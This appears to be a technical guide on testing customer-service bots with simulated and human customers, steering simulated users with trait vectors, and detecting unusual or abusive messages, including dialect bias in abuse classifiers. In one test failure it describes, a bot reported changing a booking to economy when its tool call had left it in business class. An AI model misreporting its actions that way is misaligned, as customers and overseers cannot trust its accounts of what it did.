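In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, simulated users wrote an average of 178 tokens per turn, compared with 37 for people. They gave the assistant positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow its advice in 96%, compared with 14%. The study used tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a present, so the exact figures may not apply to customer service.

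### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares people with language models at playing the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail customer service tasks. The researchers paid 451 people in the United States to take part. Three separate groups each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the bot in every conversation. The table compares the people with one of the 31 models, GPT-4o.

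| Share of customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the bot looked up the wrong flight reservation. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the bot to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

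The bot succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the bot to fail 22.2% of the time instead of 36.4%, or about six failures for every ten it actually got. The 63.6% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain the whole gap, but it may have raised the 77.8% a little because that is the highest of many results.

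A more capable model isn't reliably better at simulating customers. The researchers combined their measures of behaviour, success rates and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with automatic scoring. Participants thought the bot had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check counted as failures. They also thought it had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33% of those the check counted as successes. Either the participants or the check could be wrong, since a customer may not notice that the bot changed the wrong item, and the check may reject an acceptable alternative. A company should have someone read a sample of the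 conversations counted as failures and a sample of those counted as successes.

The participants were role-playing, though, and someone with an invented missing order has less reason to get angry than someone whose order is really missing. The researchers also discarded conversations that an automatic check rated as poor role-playing. Most participants spoke English as their main language, and only three attempted each task. The researchers counted polite or uncertain turns by matching words and phrases, which is approximate. The comparison is good evidence that these simulators were too easy, but real complaints could be even harder to handle.

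### Telling a simulator to be more difficult

One remedy is to describe the missing behaviour in the simulator's instructions. The same researchers tried this on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
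| Customer's words that came in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns switching approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Realism index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and it showed less emotion than before even though the instructions asked for frustration. The gap between the bot's success with the simulator and with people, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points. The test used one set of instructions on 50 tasks, so better wording might still work. A company that writes its own "angry customer" prompt should compare the results with real chats before relying on it.

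A simulator can also exaggerate the effect of a customer's personality. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a matching experiment on 290 people. In some scenarios a job candidate negotiated with an AI recruiter, and in others the AI had a reason to hide something, such as whether a product suited the customer. In the simulated negotiations, the candidate's agreeableness and extraversion strongly affected the results. With people, personality mattered much less than how the AI behaved. This may be partly because only 25 of the 290 participants were low in agreeableness, which left little variation to measure. But the paper cites a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which effects were two to three times as large in language models as in people.

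The newest models are better at staying in character. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models detailed profiles and tested whether a trait in the profile, such as being vegan, guided their choices when nobody mentioned it. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. But when the same situation was presented as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop application, models kept to the trait in all four only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. These results suggest that a current model would maintain an assigned bad temper better than GPT-5-mini did, but they are not evidence that its temper would resemble a real customer's.

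### Users in four countries

Averages over all users can hide groups that simulators represent especially badly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o played both the bot and the simulated users. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the bot had succeeded in five simulated runs. At each level, they measured the gap between the bot's success rates with simulated users and with people, then averaged the gaps. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

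| Group | Success with these users | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Simulated users matched Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) least well. Each group had about 40 people, who did four tasks each, so there were about 27 conversations per level. With so few, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 7 points, so the smaller differences in the table may not be real. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

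The evidence for a difference between the two American dialects is stronger. Across all ages, the bot succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers, and the average gaps were 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the bot succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of AAVE speakers, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the researchers can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

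Simulated users also made the hardest tasks look too hard. The bot failed all five simulated runs of these tasks but succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A bot that completes a task a fifth of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, and its success rate over more runs will probably be higher. That can't explain the gap on tasks with 60% success in simulation, where the bot succeeded with only 39.0% of the Americans.

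The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the bot alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people came from the user, for example through a misunderstanding or by following only part of the task. A company that tested only with simulators could spend its time fixing tool calls when its customers' main problem was not understanding what the bot was asking for.

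Changing the simulator also changed the results. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same bot succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Telling GPT-4o to be less polite made it a better match for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but a slightly worse one for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving GPT-4o a local name and city narrowed the gap for Indians by 7.9 points but widened it for Kenyans by 8.6.

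### Simulators trained on real chats

A company can simulate customers by training a model on what its real customers wrote, instead of describing them to a general-purpose model. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, did this at the telecoms company Orange, training models of no more than about a billion parameters on about 88,000 technical support chats. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated conversations from the best model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, almost as realistic as the real ones. They rated those from GPT-4o-mini the least realistic.

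A classifier trained to separate real conversations from simulated ones did better, with an accuracy of 97.7% for the Qwen model and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The models simulated both the customer and the support agent, so the classifier may have identified some conversations by an unnatural agent. When it judged single customer messages within real chats, its accuracy fell to 77.9% for Qwen and 92.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Even if each simulated conversation seems plausible to a reader, the conversations as a group can differ from real ones, for instance by including too few customers who give up halfway.

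Human judges also struggled to tell simulated users from real ones in a test of *PersonaForge* (2026), another simulator. They were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing. That test used only 64 transcripts, and the judges in both studies assessed realism, not whether a bot would succeed as often with simulated users as with real people.

Bots tend to score lower against simulators trained on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports this for assistants in general. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for rare requests in financial sales calls, using a simulator trained on about 72,000 real calls. But a low score can also mean that the simulator imitates customers poorly. In the comparison with 451 people, the bot succeeded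 less often with each of four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, and one of the four sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

This kind of training has a drawback for a company expecting new customers, because the simulator learns to imitate the old ones. The parcel company's old chats were 98% civil, so to simulate difficult customers it would need chats from the complaints line, which its staff have handled but its bot never has.

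### Trait vectors

Trait vectors change a simulated customer's manner by altering the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates them for impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence. As a language model processes each token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The method assumes that a trait such as impatience corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and it finds that direction.

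1. Write pairs of customer replies to the same message, with the same meaning but different amounts of the trait. One reply might be "Whenever you get a chance" and the other "I need this now". Four pairs were enough, and more made little difference.
2. Run each reply through the model and average the activations over its tokens at a chosen layer. This gives one list of numbers per reply, $\bar{h}_i^{+}$ for the impatient reply in pair $i$ and $\bar{h}_i^{-}$ for the patient one.
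3. Subtract the patient list from the impatient one in each pair, and average the differences over the $n$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{h}_i^{+} - \bar{h}_i^{-}\right).$$

4. While the model is writing as the customer, add a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the customer more impatient.

If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) for impatient replies and (1, 2) for patient ones, the vector would be (2, −1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (4, 4) would become (5, 3.5). Any two replies also differ in ways unrelated to impatience, but averaging over pairs tends to cancel those differences out. To choose the layer, the researchers generated conversations using each layer and asked five people which showed the trait most clearly. The method requires access to the model's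 activations, so it works on open models such as Llama but not through an ordinary commercial interface.

The main advantage of a trait vector over a prompt is that the trait lasts. He et al. asked people to compare the beginning and end of ten-turn conversations. The trait had faded in 94.3% of the conversations that relied on a prompt and in 22.9% of those that used a trait vector. In another 52.4% of the trait-vector conversations it had grown stronger, as it might with a real customer who isn't getting anywhere. Testers can also combine traits by adding their vectors. People recognised both traits in 62.5% of the mixed conversations that used vectors, compared with 37.9% of those that used prompts. When a prompt asked for impatience and incoherence together, people nearly always recognised the impatience but almost never the incoherence.

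The researchers then used a steered Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to play the customer in τ-bench's tasks, and added new tasks in telecoms and telehealth. Performance fell by an average of 4% to 20%, according to the published abstract, but the full results, averaged over the four traits, cover a wider range.

| Bot | Airline | Retail | Telecoms and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2% | −2.1% | −5.5% |
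| GPT-4o | −5.7% | −28.1% | −12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7% | −30.0% | −12.2% |
| GPT-5 | −20.4% | −39.6% | −19.9% |

In a preprint version revised in June 2026, He and colleagues give a range of 2% to 30%, which matches the table if GPT-5 is left out. The figures appear to be relative changes, so a 28.1% loss from a success rate of 55% would leave about 40%. The biggest loss was 62.6%, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. On average across all the bots and kinds of task, success rates fell by 22% with confused customers, 18% with impatient ones, 14% with sceptical ones and 12% with incoherent ones. This fits the earlier evidence that an unclear customer is often a bigger problem than an angry one.

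In one failure, the customer wanted to move several flights from business class to economy. Kimi K2 made the change for an ordinary simulated customer. A sceptical simulated customer asked why it should bother giving all these details, then gave them reluctantly. Kimi K2 called the booking tool with the cabin still set to business and reported that it had changed the booking to economy.

That failure was clearly the bot's error, but others may not be. Pushing the activations of a small model playing the customer towards confusion could also make it forget the task or give a wrong order number. Before counting a failure against the bot, a company should check that the simulated customer gave the bot enough information to complete the task, as Shim and colleagues did with their four kinds of difficult customer. The judges compared trait vectors with other ways of simulating a customer, not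 with real impatient customers, so the results show that the trait is strong and lasting but not that it is realistically strong.

### How many conversations to run

The margin of error on a success rate $p$ measured in $n$ independent conversations is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a bot succeeds in 64% of test conversations, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 100 conversations and about 3 with 1,000. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of conversations. Comparing two versions of a bot takes more conversations, because the margin on the difference between them is wider, at about 13 points with 100 conversations each and about 4 with 1,000 each.

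These margins apply to each type of customer separately. If the parcel company ran 1,200 conversations in the proportions of its complaints line, only 24 would be with sarcastic customers, and the bot's 50% success rate with them would have a margin of 20 points. With 200 conversations for each type, every margin would be between 4 and 7 points, and the company could still calculate the average by weighting the types. If the company requires 80% success with every type before release, 84% with abusive but clear customers isn't quite enough, since the true rate could be 79%.

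Repeating the same tasks adds less information than the formula suggests. Suppose the company runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and the bot either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The 1,000 conversations then provide no more information about other tasks than 50 would, and the margin of error is 13 points instead of 3. Real bots are less consistent than this, so repeats add some information, but new tasks usually add more.

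Published tests often fall short of these numbers. Agarwal and colleagues report pass rates of 50% and 100% for different personalities on the same task, but their customer support experiment had only 19 conversations. The telecoms and telehealth results in the trait-vector study come from 35 tasks with three attempts each, or about 105 conversations per trait. That is enough to detect GPT-5's loss of about a fifth, but GLM-4.5's 5.5% loss could easily be due to chance.

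### Adding a smaller test with people

The researchers who compared simulators with 451 people recommend using simulation for broad comparisons and then having people do a smaller set of the tasks. A simulator can run thousands of conversations overnight, so it is useful for finding weak spots and checking that a new version of the bot hasn't got worse. Running the tests with two or three different simulators helps show whether a result depends on one model's behavior. When deciding whether to release the bot, the company should use the success rate from the tests with people.

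For the parcel company, the human test might consist of 300 conversations: 100 with blunt customers, 100 with vague ones, and 100 with customers who are both abusive and vague. The margin of error would be about 9 points for each type and a little over 5 for all 300 together. The tasks should include some that were easy in simulation and some that were hard. If the company chose only tasks the bot had failed in simulation, its results would probably improve with people, for the same reason that results improved on the hardest tasks in the four-country study.

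The company should then check whether tests with people and tests with simulators identify the same version of the bot as better and the same customers as worst served. If the results differ, it should rely on the tests with people and correct the simulator before using it again. It needs to correct the simulator using one set of human conversations and test it on another, because a simulator adjusted to fit one set will look realistic on that set.

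Finding suitable testers takes care. Only 9% of the people whom Cohen and colleagues recruited were low in agreeableness, and all of them had a 99% approval rate from earlier paid tasks, so they were not typical of customers who complain. The parcel company could ask its complaints staff to play customers they remember, and recruit testers who speak the dialects its customers speak. Even so, none of these testers will be missing a parcel. A cautious company would therefore end the test by having the bot handle a small share of real complaints before full release, with staff ready to take over.

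## Detecting single messages unlike the training data

Staff can't check every complaint before a deployed bot replies, but a detector can do part of this work automatically. It gives each message $x$ a score $s(x)$, which should be higher for messages less like the training data, and flags the message if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The company can then pass flagged messages to staff and let the bot answer the rest.

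Researchers mostly judge these detectors by two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Confidence and energy

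The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability, which as a strangeness score is

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

A classifier's confidence can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs and still help detect them, as long as it is usually lower than on familiar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so its confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

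On text, the score worked better the more the new text differed from the training text. With a classifier trained on film reviews, it distinguished reviews of other products from film reviews with an AUROC of 95%. With a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper articles, the AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers. The program's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%.

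The energy score uses information that the softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input, in its simplest form, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)},$$

where $z_k$ is the classifier's score for intent $k$ before the softmax. Higher energy means a stranger input. A message with scores of 12 and 10 and one with scores of −8 and −10 both get 88% confidence, but their energies are −12.1 and 7.9, which shows that the second message matched neither intent well.

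In image tests with six sets of unfamiliar pictures, replacing confidence with energy cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so most of the improvement was around that threshold. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Training doesn't guarantee this, however, because adding the same number to every intent's score changes the energy without changing the softmax or the training loss. A company should check whether it holds for its own messages.

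### Distance from the training messages

Another approach is to measure how far a message is from the training messages. The classifier turns each message into an embedding $\psi(x)$ before it chooses an intent. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, average the training embeddings for each intent $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$, and score a new message by its distance from the nearest centre:

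$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\psi(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\psi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the embeddings vary around their centres in each direction, and a departure from the centre raises the score more in directions where familiar messages vary little. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A message that is 2 units from the centre only in the first number scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while one that is 2 units away only in the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

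Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data, since it has about 295,000 distinct entries for an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) finds that the method performs poorly when there are only a few examples per intent, and corrects the estimate with shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls a noisy matrix towards a simpler one.

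The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each intent forms a single cloud of roughly the same shape. Real intents may not, since some customers ask where their parcel is and others just paste a tracking number. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids the assumption by comparing a message with individual training messages. It scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest one:

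$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

The choice of $k$ affects how rare a kind of message must be before the detector flags it. In the parcel company's audit, the training data contained 180 messages that were abusive but clear and 20 that were abusive and vague. If each kind forms its own tight cluster and $k$ is 50, a new clear message has at least 50 close neighbours, so the detector doesn't flag it. A new vague message has only 20, so its 50th nearest neighbour is a different kind of message much further away, and the detector is more likely to flag it.

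### Requests outside the bot's scope

CLINC150 is the standard test of these scores for service bots. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, such as moving money between accounts or asking for a joke, and 1,200 requests that match none of them, such as "create a contact labeled mom". Paid workers wrote both kinds in a similar style, so style is of little help in telling them apart.

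Larson and colleagues used a threshold on classifiers' confidence to detect out-of-scope requests. With this method, BERT, the best classifier at the time, got 96% of in-scope requests right but caught only 52% of out-of-scope ones. It assigned the other 48% to intents it supported. When they instead trained BERT to recognise "out of scope" as a 151st intent, it caught 40%, or 59% after they raised the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250. No system they tried caught more than 66%.

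Podolskiy and colleagues got much better results on the same dataset with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The miss rate was 12.5% using confidence and 7.3% using Mahalanobis distance. The better model explains some of the improvement, but the choice of threshold probably explains a lot of it. These miss rates were measured with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar requests. Larson and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the best overall score on data containing 30 in-scope requests for every out-of-scope one, which favours accepting almost everything.

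The same issue complicates a newer comparison that also used CLINC150. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* found that a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught many more out-of-scope requests than a trained classifier, RoBERTa. The published scores imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 0.2% of in-scope requests, compared with about 3.5% for Haiku. In Podolskiy and colleagues' experiment, where RoBERTa wrongly rejected 5% of in-scope requests, it caught about 93% of out-of-scope ones, a higher rate than Haiku's. Haiku's advantage may therefore be largely due to the two systems' different thresholds for rejecting a request.

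Most of the remaining errors involve messages that closely resemble a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector also accepted "read my friend's text message". A parcel bot might similarly mistake a question about a customs charge for one about delivery fees.

Podolskiy and colleagues also tested their methods on ROSTD, a dataset closer to the problem of angry customers. Its out-of-scope messages are mainly subjective, underspecified or over-emotional, and RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance missed only 1% of them. This is encouraging for a company that wants to detect emotional messages, but the company would still have to decide whether to stop its bot from answering them.

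### Unusual messages and wrong answers

The rude customer who wanted a taxi from the hotel made an unusual request that was well within the bot's scope, and a better bot would have booked the taxi. Whether a message is unusual is a separate question from whether the bot will get it wrong. The parcel bot could receive both common and unusual messages, and it could get either kind right or wrong.

| | Bot would probably be right | Bot would probably be wrong |
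|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "Where is my parcel, please?" | "Great, thanks a lot", meant sarcastically |
| Unusual wording | "Where is order 4471, you useless machine" | "Still nothing, typical" |

A perfect detector of unusual messages would flag the bottom row. The company wants to flag the right-hand column.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks, and a classifier's confidence did not do equally well at both. With a classifier of newsgroup posts, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 89%, but familiar topics from new ones with an AUROC of only 75%. With a classifier of film reviews, the AUROC was higher for detecting reviews of other products (95%) than for detecting errors (82%).

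Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the standard scores don't properly measure unfamiliarity either. Low confidence means that the model doesn't strongly favor any one label, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous inputs. A large distance means that the embedding is unusual, but a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn the features that distinguish dogs from both, so a dog's embedding may be close to those of cars or trucks.

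This blind spot is sometimes harmless for a service bot. If insults don't affect a classifier's embedding, a distance score computed from that embedding will miss them, but they can't change the chosen intent either. The dangerous case is a message whose embedding is close to those of the training messages but whose meaning is new, such as the sarcastic thanks.

Li and colleagues' test on text can be read in the same way. They tested four confidence-based scores on BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using two other datasets. The miss rates were above 95% on one dataset and above 92% on the other. One of the datasets, SNLI, has the same task with different sentences, so BART may well have classified many of them correctly, in which case it was not a mistake to accept them.

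Trying to improve a detector can also make the bot less accurate. Outlier exposure, a popular method, trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unusual examples. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, it improved the detection of most new kinds of object but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Similarly, if a parcel company trained its bot to have low confidence on every insult, the bot might answer fewer rude but clear requests correctly.

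Adding an "anything else" category is no more reliable. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly classified bottles and cans as anything else, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Similarly, a customer service classifier with only swear words as its examples of anything else would have trouble placing vague or sarcastic messages in that category.

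The parcel company can test how well its detector picks out unusual kinds of message and how well it picks out messages the bot answered wrongly. Staff label a few hundred messages for both, and the company computes the detector's AUROC for each label. If the detector does well on the first and poorly on the second, it will mostly interrupt conversations that were going well.

### Scores for language models

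A bot built on a language model may have no list of intents, so a detector may have no classifier scores to use. It can instead use the model's hidden states (its activations for each token) or the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, which was given other news articles, Reddit posts and casual chat conversations.

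| Miss rate | CNN and Daily Mail news | Reddit posts | Casual chat | Average of all four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 92% | 2% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours, input | 99% | 51% | 3% | 61% |
| AP-OOD, input | 13% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Perplexity of the summary | 78% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Entropy of the summary | 79% | 30% | 51% | 56% |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The fourth test set, which is included in the averages, contains articles from 38 news publications.

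Chat was easy to recognise from the input. News from another publisher was much harder to recognise, and the two older distance scores missed nearly all of it. Abusive messages to a parcel bot are on the same subject as civil ones, so they may also be harder to recognise than chat, as the other publisher's news was.

AP-OOD, the new method, did better because it learns several sets of weights, each giving some tokens more influence than others, instead of taking the plain average of a text's hidden states. Suppose familiar texts have two tokens with states near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while unfamiliar ones have states near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are near (0, 0), so a detector that uses the average can't separate them. For a service bot, the weighting could matter when a long, otherwise ordinary message contains one insult or odd phrase.

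The advantage was much smaller on English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD's best average miss rate was 70%, against 77% for perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few correct translations, so a surprising one suggests a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries. By the same reasoning, token probabilities may be more useful when a bot fills in a refund tool's fields than when it writes a friendly reply.

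These experiments used models far smaller than those behind current service bots, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work. Large models are harder to study partly because developers keep their training data private, and the data are so broad that it is hard to say what falls outside them. A company can avoid this problem by comparing new messages with its own past chats. If its provider doesn't expose hidden states, the company can compute the embeddings with a separate open model.

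Another score suits companies that have fine-tuned a model on their own chats. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares the probability that the fine-tuned model gives a text with the probability from the model before fine-tuning:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

This could correct perplexity's weakness with common insults such as "you useless machine". A model tuned on polite chats should find the phrase harder to predict than the base model does, which raises the score. An order number is hard for both models to predict, so its effect largely cancels out. The paper reports that the ratio works surprisingly well in various settings with no extra training. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust The Typical* that running two models takes too much computation, and that such methods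 assume the base model covers every kind of anomaly.

Disagreement among sampled answers is a more direct sign of whether the bot will handle a message correctly. The developer runs the bot several times on the same message, with some randomness, and compares the results. Comparing actions makes more sense than comparing wording, because two differently phrased replies can both lead to the same refund. If three of five runs choose a refund and two choose tracking, the bot's choice of action is uncertain. Hofmann and colleagues distinguish this kind of check, which looks for questions a model is unlikely to answer truthfully, from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for unfamiliar inputs.

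Sampling several answers takes several times as much computation as generating one, and it only detects errors that vary from run to run. A bot that has learned to treat messages without courtesy words as complaints will label a blunt request a complaint in all five samples, so sampling will miss the error.

### Abuse classifiers and dialect

A company worried about abusive customers could also use a classifier trained to recognise abuse. Ganguly and colleagues compared several such classifiers with their own general detector, T3, which learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no toxic ones. T3 uses three embedding models to check whether a new text's embeddings lie among those of the safe prompts.

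With each threshold set to catch 95% of toxic texts, the better version of T3 wrongly flagged between 2% and 19% of safe texts across six collections of toxic text. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, wrongly flagged between 11% and 52%, though it did slightly better than T3 on one collection of online comments (14% against 17%).

This comparison favours the general detector. The safe texts were instructions written for AI assistants, whereas the toxic ones came from sources such as tweets and online comments, so a detector could separate them largely by recognising instructions rather than toxicity. When Ganguly and colleagues took safe and harmful replies from the same dataset, every method did about as well as guessing. They attribute this to the dataset, where even "safe" replies contain profanity. But a parcel company's civil and abusive messages also come from the same source, so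 T3's results on tweets are weak evidence of how well it would work there. A fairer test would use civil and abusive messages from one complaints line.

An abuse classifier is the more natural choice for estimating how many customers are abusive. It predicts the bot's mistakes poorly, because it flags clear requests that contain insults and misses vague requests that don't. It can also treat some groups of customers unfairly.

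Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. With all five datasets, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes another 2019 experiment, by Sap and colleagues, in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive".

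The people who label the training data cause part of the problem. In the same experiment, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The review cites later work in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

Newer tools have not removed the bias. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tested toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube comments, tweets and interview transcripts, and still found bias against African American English expressions in most of the tools after accounting for differences in grammar and meaning.

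Suppose the parcel company's abuse classifier flags 5% of civil messages in Standard American English and 10% of civil messages in African American English. If a flag triggers a warning about language, civil customers writing in African American English are twice as likely to get one. Switching to a general detector may not help, because a dialect that is rare in the training data is unusual by definition. The company should measure the rate of false flags for each dialect, using messages labelled by speakers of that dialect.

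### Thresholds and base rates

The usual way to set a threshold uses only familiar messages. Liu and colleagues choose one that lets the detector accept a high share of them. With 1,000 held-out familiar messages, the company could sort the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold just above the 950th, which would flag about 5% of familiar messages. The company would need examples of unfamiliar messages to measure how many of those the detector catches. The 5% rate may also change if civil customers on the new line write more bluntly than the old ones did.

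How useful the flags are also depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones. Suppose also that the bot is again wrong on 5% of civil messages and 30% of abusive ones, whether or not they are flagged. The table shows the results for the parcel company's two mixes of customers.

| Per 10,000 messages | 2% abusive | 30% abusive |
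|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages flagged | 160 | 2,400 |
| Abusive messages missed | 40 | 600 |
| Civil messages flagged | 490 | 350 |
| All flags | 650 | 2,750 |
| Share of flags that are abusive | 25% | 87% |
| Flagged messages the bot would get wrong | 73 | 738 |
| Share of flags the bot would get wrong | 11% | 27% |

With 2% abuse, three out of four flags are false alarms. With 30%, only about one in eight is. The detector is the same in both cases, and so is its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common abuse is. In general, if a share $a$ of messages is abusive, the share of flags that are correct is

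$$\frac{0.80\,a}{0.80\,a + 0.05\,(1-a)},$$

which passes one half when $a$ is about 6%. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend reporting a second measure alongside AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, because it does take these base rates into account.

The bottom rows matter more if the aim is to prevent mistakes. Even on the complaints line, the bot would have answered 73% of the flagged messages correctly. The flagged messages would include 59% of the bot's errors on that line, but only 13% with the original mix, where most errors are on civil messages.

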